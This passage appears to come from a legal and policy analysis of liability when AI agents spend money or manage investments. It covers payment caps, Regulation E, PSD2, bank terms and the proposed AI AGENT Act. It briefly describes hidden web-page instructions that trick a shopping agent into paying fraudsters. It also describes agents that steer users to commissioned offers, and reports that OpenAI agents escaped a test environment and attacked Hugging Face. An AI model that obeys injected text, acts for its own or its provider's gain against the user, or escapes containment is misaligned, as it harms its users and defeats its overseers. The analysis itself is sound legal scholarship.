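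Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, propose a more limited status. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI system could be subject to sanctions without getting a vote. They draw on maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship whose owner is out of reach and sell it to pay for the harm it did. A court could similarly seize an AI system's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

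This is better than nothing for an AI system with no identifiable owner, which is their main concern, but it would do little for Jonas. Unlike a ship, software is easy to copy and may fetch nothing at auction. The investments the AI agent manages already belong to the trusts, so paying Jonas out of them would mean using his own money or another beneficiary's. The new status could even harm him if the trust company argued that the AI agent, as a person, had made the decision and should bear the blame.

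Guardianship has a different weakness, which is that a guardian looks after the interests of the thing in its charge. Leibo and colleagues describe the example of New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017 and towards which the local Māori people have duties of care. Jonas would need someone to look after his own interests, and an AI system's guardian on this model might well oppose him in court.

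The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law may already allow something close to personhood for software. A founder would set up a limited liability company whose operating agreement commits it to do whatever a piece of software decides, then leave the company to carry on with no members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this. Even if they did, a company that offers its services as a trustee generally needs a licence or charter.

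If it did work, Jonas would have a company to sue, but there would be no person behind it. If such a company were trustee of 300 trusts like his, lost $48,000 on each and had $300,000 of its own, it would owe $14.4 million and could pay each trust about $1,000. A legislature could require more capital or insurance, and an insurer would have a strong reason to supervise the software. Jonas would still have no human trustee whom he could question, or whom a judge could order to explain what had happened to his money.

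## Bank accounts, spending limits and unauthorised payments

An AI agent can spend only the money it can access. If Mara gives her agent a card with a total spending limit of $500, the card issuer enforces that limit on a system the agent cannot change. The limit therefore holds even if the AI model misreads her request and the provider promises her nothing in its terms.

The trust company could protect Jonas in a similar way. If it had given the AI agent an account holding only $40,000 of his $400,000, the agent could have put at most that amount into the falling company in March. The 40% drop would then have cost the trust $16,000 instead of $48,000. The trust company's staff would have had to approve adding any more money to the account.

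### What a $500 limit blocks

Mara can cap her AI agent's spending in three main ways. She can open a separate account, put $500 in it and turn off overdrafts. She can get a virtual card, a card number that the issuer creates for one purpose, with its own limit and expiry date. Or she can sign a payment mandate, a digital document that sets out what the agent may buy, for how much and until when. The mandate in the table allows one laptop for at most $500 including tax, within 24 hours.

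| What the AI agent tries to buy | Account holding $500 | Virtual card, $500 in total | Signed mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $900 laptop | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| A laptop at $450 when the same one costs $425 elsewhere | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A $480 laptop with 8% sales tax, $518.40 in all | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| A $300 phone | Allowed | Allowed, unless the card works only at certain shops | Blocked, if software checks the item |
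| A $480 laptop, tax included, with a $15-a-month support plan | First month allowed, second blocked | First month allowed, second blocked | Plan blocked, if software checks the item |
| A $480 laptop, tax included, after Mara presses "stop" | Allowed, unless she has emptied the account | Allowed, unless she has frozen the card | Allowed, unless the system has cancelled the mandate |

A card limited to $500 a month, rather than $500 in total, would keep paying the support plan's $15 charge for years. A tight cap can block a purchase Mara wants, such as the laptop, which costs $480 before tax but more than $500 with tax. If she raises the cap to $550 to cover the tax, the higher cap would also allow a worse deal.

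None of the three controls catches the $450 laptop purchase. Mara could set the cap at $430 if she already knew the model and its usual price, but by then she would have done much of the AI agent's work.

### A payment mandate, step by step

Google published the first version of its Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. Under that version, a purchase that Mara delegates and then leaves alone works like this:

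1. Her AI agent turns her request into an "intent mandate". It contains a description in plain language and an expiry time. She can add approved shops, product codes and a requirement that the purchase be refundable.
2. Mara reads the mandate and signs it with a digital key, typically one stored on her phone.
3. The AI agent finds a laptop and asks the shop for an offer. The shop replies with a signed "cart mandate" that lists the item and the total price.
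4. The AI agent checks the cart against the intent mandate. If Mara asked for a final say, or the shop doubts that the laptop fits her request, she has to approve the cart herself.
5. A "payment mandate" goes to the card network and her bank. It shows them that an AI agent took part and whether Mara was present for the final approval.
6. The bank pays, declines or asks Mara to confirm.

Nobody can alter a signed document without leaving a trace, so a shop that listed $480 in the cart but charged $900 would struggle to defend the charge in a dispute.

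The first version's data format also had no separate field for a maximum price. Mara's $500 limit would have been part of the plain-language description, which software then had to interpret.

Banks also need to know the limits a customer has set for an AI agent. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference. A payment mandate only partly solves this problem, because it shows the bank that an AI agent is involved but may not include the limits that Mara signed.

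### When a payment counts as unauthorised

If a cap fails, or Mara never set one, she may still be able to get the money back from her bank. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit card transactions and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts in the United States. Under the regulation, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

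A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it a card, code or other means of access to the account, even if that person went further than the consumer allowed. Under the official commentary, someone who lends a relative a debit card for groceries is fully liable if the relative uses it to buy a television. This exclusion ends once the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised.

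For transfers that are unauthorised, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports it.

| When Mara tells the bank | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that her card or login was lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | No cap on later transfers that a report in time would have prevented |

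Suppose a thief takes $480 on Monday with Mara's stolen card, and she notices the same day. If she calls the bank by Wednesday, she loses at most $50. If the thief takes another $700 on Friday and she doesn't call until the following Monday, she can lose $500, provided the bank shows that a call by Wednesday would have prevented the second theft.

A customer's carelessness does not raise these limits. The commentary gives the example of writing a PIN on the card. The Act also requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

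Jonas gets none of this protection, because Regulation E excludes accounts that a bank holds under a genuine trust agreement. But he may be able to monitor the account. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version that took effect in May, entitles beneficiaries named in a trust document to online access, generally view-only, to the trust's account. With that access, Jonas could have noticed the $120,000 holding in March instead of the following January.

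### Who initiated the payment?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent is not one. A payment by Mara's AI agent can therefore be read either as Mara's own, made using the agent as a tool, or as the provider's, made using software that it runs. Colliander (2026) points out in *Bankerna*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, that neither regulators nor courts have yet decided whether an AI agent counts as someone to whom the customer gave access.

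| What happens | If Mara made the payment | If the provider made the payment |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent misreads "under $500" and spends $900 | Authorised | Excluded, because she gave the provider access |
| A web page tricks it into paying a fraudster $480 | Authorised, unless the fraudster counts as the initiator | Excluded, with the same exception |
| A thief steals her login from the provider and takes $480 | Unauthorised, because the thief initiated it | Unauthorised, for the same reason |

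When the AI agent misunderstands an instruction, Mara loses under both interpretations. The bank would also call her $900 laptop a benefit. Any claim she has is against the provider or the shop.

The hardest case is an AI agent that has been tricked. If a human assistant pays a fake invoice believing it is real, the bank can still treat the payment as authorised. If the same rule applies to an AI agent, Mara bears the loss. But hidden text on a web page can control software much more directly than a lie controls a person, as planted instructions sometimes did in Liu's tests. Mara could argue that the fraudster initiated the payment through her AI agent, as a burglar might use a computer she had left logged in. That argument is fairly good if the hidden text dictated the payee and the amount. It is much weaker if the AI agent chose a fake shop because its prices looked attractive.

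Theft is the simplest case. Mara gave access to the provider, not the thief, so the exclusion should not apply. How much she can lose depends on whether she meets the reporting deadlines.

The two readings also differ over what happens when Mara changes her mind. Suppose she presses "stop" in the provider's app at 10:00, which gives the bank no notice. At 10:03 she calls the bank to say that the provider is no longer authorised, and at 10:05 the AI agent buys the $480 laptop. If the provider made the payment, her call ended the exclusion, and she has a good claim as long as she doesn't keep the laptop. If the AI agent was only her tool, there was no other person whose authority she could end. She should therefore also ask the bank to freeze the card.

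She can also stop the payments for the $15 support plan, because consumers have a separate right to stop a regular transfer from their account by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due.

A credit card falls under a different statute, the Truth in Lending Act, which limits liability for unauthorised use to $50 even if the cardholder reports it late. But the Act treats a payment as authorised if the person who made it had apparent authority, so Mara's earlier dealings with the AI agent could count against her. Card companies can offer more protection than the law requires. According to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*, American Express is extending its safeguards to purchases by AI agents and checking that they match what the user intended.

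### What US banks did in autumn 2026

In October, three of the largest US banks restricted outside AI agents. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi does not let them log in to customer accounts or make transactions on its platforms. Bank of America limited their access to deposits, and JPMorgan Chase said it would block them until it had built its own tools to protect customers. The brokerage Charles Schwab took the same position and was blocking Meta's Muse assistant dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Customers could still let approved services read their balances.

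These restrictions mainly affect AI agents that log in to a bank account. Mara's agent can still pay a shop by card. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* mentions Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets approved AI agents make card payments, and a credit card that the broker Robinhood launched for AI agents in May.

The banks also rewrote their terms to make customers responsible for what outside AI agents do:

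- **JPMorgan Chase** changed its digital services terms on October 27. As Colliander describes them, they bar third parties from logging in with a customer's details, and a customer who lets an outside AI agent in anyway accepts all the losses. JPMorgan Chase's website terms also make users responsible if an AI agent misinterprets instructions or "exceeds the authority you gave it".
- **Citi** updated its user agreement in November. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reports that customers answer for the actions of outside AI agents that act for them. Colliander adds that this includes losses after someone hacks the AI tool or it leaks the customer's login. Citi's own AI agents fall outside the new terms.
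- **PNC** changed its terms in the same week as Citi, and **Citizens** e-mailed its customers a similar message.
- **Wells Fargo** brought in new terms on November 24. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that it may treat an AI tool's requests "as if they came directly from you" and may block some tools.

The Wells Fargo terms attracted the most attention because of their rules for withdrawing an AI agent's authority. According to Colliander, the customer must keep proof that they withdrew it and show the proof to the bank on request, and remains responsible until the bank has been told. A spokesperson explained that customers can grant and withdraw authority outside the bank's systems, where the bank may not see it.

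The banks give several reasons for the restrictions. JPMorgan Chase warned of thousands of "rogue agents". Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and rules on who is liable for a payment that AI authorises. It also wants customers to be able to trace money that an AI agent has moved. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions.

Critics reply that the banks also benefit from keeping the AI agents out. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo calculated that paying 3% on this money would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. An AI agent could move a customer's spare cash every night to whichever account paid the most interest. Someone with $5,000 in a checking account earns $5 a year at the average rate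 of 0.1%, and would earn $200 at 4%.

The $47 billion figure is based on the banks paying 3% on all those dollars, which is unlikely because many customers would leave their money where it is. But even a fraction of it is a strong motive. Luca Cian, a University of Virginia professor whom Colliander quotes, observes that the banks are locking out other companies' AI agents while building their own. JPMorgan Chase, for instance, is working on its own service for moving spare cash.

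Both motives are probably real, and how the banks relax the restrictions should show which matters more. A bank worried mainly about fraud and liability could accept an outside AI agent that works from a capped account and needs the customer's approval for each transfer. If the bank still refused to let that agent move $5,000 to a better savings account, the fraud explanation would be much less convincing.

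### Can the new terms override Regulation E?

Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (15 U.S.C. 1693l), an agreement cannot waive a consumer's rights under the Act, although it can add to them. Colliander notes that Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase apply their new terms only as far as the law allows. The terms therefore affect Mara's three cases differently.

If the AI agent misreads an instruction, the terms make little difference to Mara, because she already bears the loss under Regulation E. If a thief uses a stolen login, a term like Citi's conflicts with the Act. Mara owes at most $50 if she reports the theft within two business days, and a contract cannot raise that to $480 on the grounds that the login leaked from an AI company she had chosen.

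The hardest case is again the AI agent that has been tricked. A bank could argue that its terms waive nothing and only record that the customer authorises whatever her AI agent does. Mara could answer that the ban on waivers would be pointless if a bank could use its standard terms to label every payment as authorised. She seems right about that, but she still has to show that the fraudster initiated the payment. If the provider initiated it, the exclusion applies regardless of the bank's terms.

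Wells Fargo's demand for proof is also open to challenge. A customer gives notice under Regulation E by taking the steps reasonably needed to inform the bank, in person, by phone or in writing. She does not have to show that she has cancelled the AI agent's access with its provider. If the bank refused Mara a refund only because she had no screenshot, it would probably be adding a condition the Act does not allow.

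Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked American Banker what happens if a customer can prove that she told the AI agent to stop, but it carries on. If the agent's provider counts as the person making the payments, the answer depends on whether the customer also told the bank.

The bank already had a similar rule for people. The May version of Wells Fargo's agreement made customers responsible for all their human delegates' actions, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited it. But Wells Fargo also let customers limit some delegates to viewing an account. Similar limits on AI agents, with a spending cap, would protect Mara better than a duty to keep evidence.

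A contract term that no court would enforce can still do harm, because a customer who reads that she is responsible for a loss may never ask for a refund. Courts may also take years to rule on such terms, since Wells Fargo's agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration and rules out class actions. Regulators could act sooner. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

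### Consent and authentication in the EU and UK

European law puts more of the protection before the payment. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. For most electronic payments, the bank must also carry out strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two of something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) and is (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the approval must be tied to a specific amount and payee, and a change to either makes it invalid.

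If Mara lived in Dublin, her banking app would typically show her the amount, €450, and the shop's name before she approved the payment. She would notice if the laptop cost €900, but not if there were a cheaper offer elsewhere.

The rule makes it harder to use an AI agent that buys things while its user is asleep, but there are exceptions. A bank can skip the check for online payments of up to €30 (within certain limits), payments to payees the customer has listed as trusted, and payments of up to €500 if the bank's fraud rate is low enough. It can also skip the check for later payments in a series of equal amounts to the same payee, so the support plan could renew every month after a single approval.

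A customer can also agree to let a shop charge her card later. If that agreement did not state the exact amount, and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected, she has eight weeks to ask for a refund. This could help Mara with a €900 charge, though the bank would look at her past spending and her contract.

Under PSD2, the bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the bank did not require strong authentication, the customer bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. Otherwise she bears at most €50, but she can lose the whole amount if she was grossly negligent. The gross negligence rule makes the bank's terms more important than in the United States, because a bank could argue that a customer was grossly negligent if she gave an AI agent her password against a clear warning. The bank cannot simply use its terms to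 make her liable in more cases, because PSD2 bars terms that leave customers worse off than its rules unless the directive permits them.

PSD2 also gives customers a way around a bank's refusal. A company licensed as a payment initiation service can start payments from a customer's account with her consent, and the bank can refuse it access only for objective, documented reasons related to fraud or unauthorised use. If Mara's provider held such a licence, an Irish bank could not block the provider's AI agent just to keep her deposits. She would also have a regulated company to complain about.

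The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 follow the same model, with a £35 limit instead of €50. Since October 2024, British banks must also reimburse many customers, up to £85,000, if fraudsters deceive them into sending a bank transfer. That rule would help Mara if a fraudster had fooled her, but it is less clear that it applies if the fraudster fooled only her AI agent.

EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a new Payment Services Regulation to replace much of PSD2, but its main rules apply only after a transition period. Until then, an Irish bank has to judge an AI agent's payment under rules written for people making payments themselves.

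## Statutory rights that a contract cannot waive

A bank cannot take away Mara's rights under Regulation E in its terms, but that regulation covers only payments. It doesn't give her a right to see her AI agent's records or to have the agent choose in her interest. Congress could create such rights and stop providers from removing them in their terms of service. The fullest proposal so far is the AI AGENT Act, short for the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act.

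Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. The Senate record lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The introduced bill has the same number of pages as the draft and cites the same federal statutes. A summary of the bill by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also matches the draft on the main points, so the draft's wording is probably close to the bill's. If both chambers don't pass the bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

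### What the bill would give users

Section 3(a) gives every user of a large online platform the right to appoint an AI agent to act there "on the same terms as a user". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. Retailers, social networks, AI services and personal finance companies can qualify. Amazon would, but a specialist laptop shop would not, so it could keep turning away Mara's AI agent. The right might also apply to JPMorgan Chase, the largest of the banks that shut out AI agents in October, because it has said it serves more than 80 million American consumers.

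The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) argues that software with access to a person's e-mail and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". Section 3(g) lists the duties this involves.

| Duty of the AI agent | In Mara's purchase | Where it may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Take no benefit at the user's expense | It could not choose the $450 laptop for the $90 commission | The ban covers a benefit to the AI agent, but the commission goes to the provider |
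| Cause no foreseeable harm, and keep to the user's directions and reasonable expectations | It could not buy a $900 laptop | People may disagree about what to expect from a new kind of product |
| Act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person | It would have to compare laptops properly | Nobody has settled what prudent care means for software |
| Keep real-time records and show them on request | She could check the purchase as it happened | An offer that it found and rejected may not count as an "action" |
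| Pass on no authority without express, specific and revocable consent | It would have to ask before another company's AI agent tested discount codes | She may approve such requests unread |
| Use her data only for the task | Her shopping history could not go to advertisers | A provider may define the task broadly |

The first duty allows some commissions. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* allows an AI agent to earn money from affiliate links, so long as it does not put its own interests ahead of the consumer's. Mara's provider could therefore take a commission from the $425 seller, but not for sending her to the $450 seller. Unlike the Stanford proposal for a fiduciary duty, the bill does not require the extra $25 to be "material" for this to be a breach.

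The bill would also make it easier to stop an AI agent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have 180 days to write rules that give users a simple way to withdraw authority and a way to tell the platform promptly. If a large retailer got Mara's "stop" message at 10:01, it could hardly rely on apparent authority at 10:05. But under section 3(f) the retailer "may" cut off an AI agent after a revocation, and nothing in that section requires it to. The bill also has no rule on who pays if the message doesn't arrive until 10:10.

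### Why consent would not be enough

Under section 3(g)(3), no contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent" can waive, limit or modify these duties. This goes further than agency law, in which a principal who knows all the material facts can agree to a conflict of interest.

The stricter rule suits consumers who accept terms without reading them. If consent were enough to waive the duties, every provider could add a waiver to its sign-up screen, and the duties would disappear for nearly everyone. But the rule also prevents informed adults from making a bargain they might want. If Mara buys little online, she might prefer a free AI agent that sometimes costs her $25 to a neutral one at $20 a month, or $240 a year.

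That objection is somewhat weaker once commissions are allowed. A free AI agent could still earn money from sellers, as long as the commissions didn't change which products it chose. It could also show ads that don't depend on tracking the user. The bill would rule out only the part of the business that depends on steering people toward worse deals, which few people would knowingly accept.

The ban on waivers would also prevent a provider from narrowing Mara's "reasonable expectations" by adding a term that tells her to expect sponsored choices. Its effect on liability caps is less clear, because a provider could argue that the bill protects only the duties and leaves the company free to limit what it pays for breaking them.

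### Registration, certification and fines

Under the bill, a provider would have to register with the FTC before its AI agent could use the interfaces that platforms must open. The FTC could accept the provider's own statement that it complies. The FTC or a certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, so an AI agent could apparently shop for almost six months before any outsider examined it. People who run an AI agent for themselves, such as a hobbyist with open-source software on a home computer, would also have to register, because the bill counts them as providers.

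Independent certifiers could publish standards at least as strict as the bill's duties and test AI agents against them periodically. A certificate would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so the FTC would treat the agent as compliant until evidence showed otherwise. A certifier could not get most of its revenue from any single provider or platform. But one that earned a fifth of its revenue from each of five providers would meet this requirement and still have a reason not to fail any of their agents.

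The FTC could remove a provider from the register, which would close the platforms' interfaces to its AI agents. It could also seek fines, because the bill treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices and counts each affected user as a separate violation. The maximum civil penalty for breaking such a rule was $53,088 per violation in 2025. If a provider steered 10,000 users to a laptop that cost each of them $25 too much, the users would lose $250,000 and the provider could in theory be fined up to about $531 million. Courts would set a far lower fine in practice, and the FTC must show that the company knew, or in the circumstances must have known, that the rule forbade its conduct. Counting by user would still make it expensive for a provider to take small amounts from many people.

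The drafting weakens this threat. Section 3(g) places the duties on the AI agent, which cannot pay a fine. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its AI agents comply, and it is liable for their violations when these form "a pattern or practice". A provider with reasonable safeguards might therefore owe nothing for a single bad purchase, even a costly one.

Mara could not sue under the bill. Section 4(e) lets her file a complaint, and the FTC decides whether to act. The drafters probably left out a right to sue deliberately, because the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes another bill in the same package that lets people sue over sexual images of them made with AI.

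A customer may get her money back without suing, because the FTC can ask a court to order refunds when a company breaks one of its rules. A 2010 statute on online subscriptions gives the agency the same power. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case that relied on that statute, including $1.5 billion in refunds to people who had signed up for Prime. Hardly any of those customers would have sued on their own. But the FTC chooses which cases to bring, and a provider that cheats a few hundred people may never attract its attention.

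### Who pays when the AI agent gets it wrong

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle when an AI agent legally binds its user. Courts would still apply agency law and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, but the new system would give them more evidence. If Mara appointed her AI agent through the retailer's own interface, that would be strong evidence of apparent authority. The bill also directs NIST to find or develop standards for credentials limited in scope, which could be used to show the retailer her $500 limit.

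The bill doesn't allocate losses either. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The duty to respect reasonable expectations may cover that mistake, but the bill doesn't specify whether the hotel, the provider or the user bears the extra cost. The closest provision in the draft is for a working group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to protect "businesses and the Government", but not consumers, against harm from fraud, misuse and honest mistakes by AI agents.

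At a Senate hearing on September 30, Senator Josh Hawley promised legislation to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Such a law might help a company whose systems an AI agent had broken into, but it would not obviously help someone whose own agent bought the wrong laptop.

Jonas would gain nothing directly from the AI AGENT Act, because its duties and records are for the user who authorised the AI agent.

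### When a platform refuses a person's AI agent

A right to appoint an AI agent matters because platforms have tried to keep such agents out. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of what the user sees and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's own browser communicates with the shop.

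Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar Californian law. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports Amazon's complaints that Comet broke the store's terms of service, made shopping there worse and put privacy at risk. Amazon also argued that it had to filter AI traffic out of its figures before it could charge advertisers.

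In March 2026 a district judge barred the assistant from the store while the case went on. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the order as applying an older principle to AI agents: a platform can shut out a third party even if the platform's users want to let it in. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order the same month (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon*, 2026) and set it aside on August 4.

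The court reasoned that the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, that this word means a person, and that the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, the court concluded that the user accessed the store, with the assistant's help. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals for using an AI browser. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith's remark that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called the assistant "uniquely reckless" when it asked the full court to reconsider. The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10, and the lawsuit continues in the district court.

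In Amazon's case against Perplexity over its AI shopping agent, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two anti-hacking laws against one product design. ZwillGen notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss required by statute, or whether a developer could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs outside contract) for what its AI agent does. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers now face AI traffic that no statute lets them bar.

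If Mara's AI agent runs on the provider's servers and contacts the shop from there, a court could find that the provider, rather than Mara, is accessing the shop's computers. The ruling would then protect her choice of AI agent much less. The provider could respond by having the agent contact the shop from Mara's own device, but the agent would then stop working when she closes her laptop.

Amazon can also enforce its terms of service, as the Ninth Circuit confirmed in a footnote. LinkedIn, for example, failed to stop the data company hiQ under the anti-hacking statute, but then established that hiQ had breached its user agreement and obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the user is also the one who breaks its terms, so Amazon could close Mara's account for using a tool that the anti-hacking law lets her use.

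The AI AGENT Act would largely prevent that on big platforms, because it forbids changes to terms of use that unreasonably deny access to authorised AI agents. But Davis Wright Tremaine observes that the bill assumes AI agents will connect through a separate interface, and doesn't deal with one that controls the user's own browser. The provider of such an agent might see no need to register, because its product would work without the interface. The provider could also argue that it owes none of the bill's duties, because the definition covers only software that acts in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable" way. The least transparent products would then have the fewest obligations. Congress could avoid this by applying the duties to any AI agent that acts on a user's behalf, whether or not it uses the interface.

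### Who should have the final say over access

Platforms have good reason to worry about the cost of serving AI agents. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. Even at one check a minute, 100,000 agents would send a shop 144 million requests a day, nearly all without a sale. The bill lets platforms set reasonable thresholds and charge for traffic above them in proportion to the cost. A provider that thinks the fee is too high can ask the FTC to review it. This seems sensible, since heavy users would pay for the load they create.

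Security risks are harder to estimate. On July 16 Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, announced that AI agents had hacked part of its systems. OpenAI then reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. In a follow-up investigation cited by Davis Wright Tremaine, the evaluation group METR found that about 700 of them had carried out the attack. No consumer had appointed those agents, and a register of shopping assistants would not have stopped them. But a law that makes platforms open an interface to outside software also gives attackers one more thing to attack. Even a registered AI agent with valid permission could do damage if it obeyed instructions hidden in a web page.

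A platform's security warnings also deserve some suspicion. Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and ads have little effect on an AI agent that goes straight to the cheapest offer. Amazon also runs its own shopping assistant. If the platform alone decided which AI agents were safe, it could use security as a pretext to shut out competitors.

Giving users the final say has the opposite weakness. Mara can judge whether an AI agent finds her good laptops, but not whether it is secure, and a bad choice could also expose other customers. An independent certifier could test the agent's security, but it would not know about an attack that began an hour ago, and it would depend on fees from the companies it tests.

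Under the bill, the user chooses the AI agent, the FTC and certifiers check the provider, and the platform can refuse access under published security standards. A platform that refuses must report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days in the June draft. The provider can appeal, and the FTC can restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported.

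During those 14 days the platform can keep the AI agent out. An agent sent to buy a laptop in a weekend sale would miss the sale, and a retailer could block agents this way every November. A better rule would let a platform block an AI agent immediately if it sees signs of an attack, but otherwise require it to keep a certified agent connected until the dispute is over. The user should always have the final decision on withdrawing an agent's authority, so a platform that receives Mara's revocation should have to act on it.

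### In Europe, the deployer chooses the overseer

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These articles don't give the person affected by the system the right to choose the overseer or stop the system.

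These rules would rarely apply to Mara or Jonas. The high-risk list includes recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not ordinary shopping or the management of a trust's investments. A consumer who uses an AI agent for her own purposes isn't a deployer under the Act, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them for the listed uses to December 2, 2027.

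Suppose Mara lives in Dublin and a bank relies on an AI system to refuse her a mortgage. A bank employee would oversee the system. If the decision significantly affected Mara in a way she considered harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 would let her ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An explanation could help her challenge the refusal, but Article 86 does not let her correct the system or change the outcome.

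Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with that person, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

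This right was designed for decisions that an organisation makes about someone. If an Irish trustee let software decide whether to pay Jonas's tuition fees, he would have a good case for a human review. His case would be much weaker for the software's choice of shares, which is a decision about the trust's money and may involve no data about him. Mara could argue that a €900 purchase has a legal effect on her because she owes the price, but a review after the sale would not undo her contract with the shop.

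The European Law Institute's model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts, adopted in 2025, come closer to Mara's situation. They start by treating a digital assistant's actions as those of the consumer who uses it, an issue the AI AGENT Act leaves open. The institute's work also covers the consumer's ability to set the assistant's parameters and the supplier's conflicts of interest. But the rules are proposals for legislators, and she could not rely on them in court until a country or the EU enacted them.

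### What regulators can do under existing law

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices, so the FTC can act against a dishonest provider without a statute about AI agents. If a provider advertises that its AI agent "finds you the best price" but the agent secretly ranks sellers by commission, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive. The FTC is less likely to act when an agent simply makes a mistake, because it would have to show that the provider misled people or caused substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid.

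Section 5 is weak on refunds and fines. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use the quicker route it had preferred for obtaining refunds in federal court, and a first violation of section 5 alone normally brings no fine. The AI AGENT Act would change this by giving the agency a specific rule to enforce, which is one reason to want the statute even though much of the worst conduct is already illegal.

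Britain also relies mainly on existing law. The four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which regulate competition and consumer protection, finance, communications and data protection, published a joint statement on the agentic economy on October 30, 2026. The consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, has the most useful powers for someone in Mara's position. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide, without going to court first, that a company broke consumer law, and to fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It can also make the company compensate customers. A provider with £50 million in turnover would face a maximum fine of £5 million, which is a strong reason not to hide commissions. The authority would still have to discover any hidden commissions, most likely from the provider's system prompts and commission contracts.

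## Proving a breach and recovering the loss

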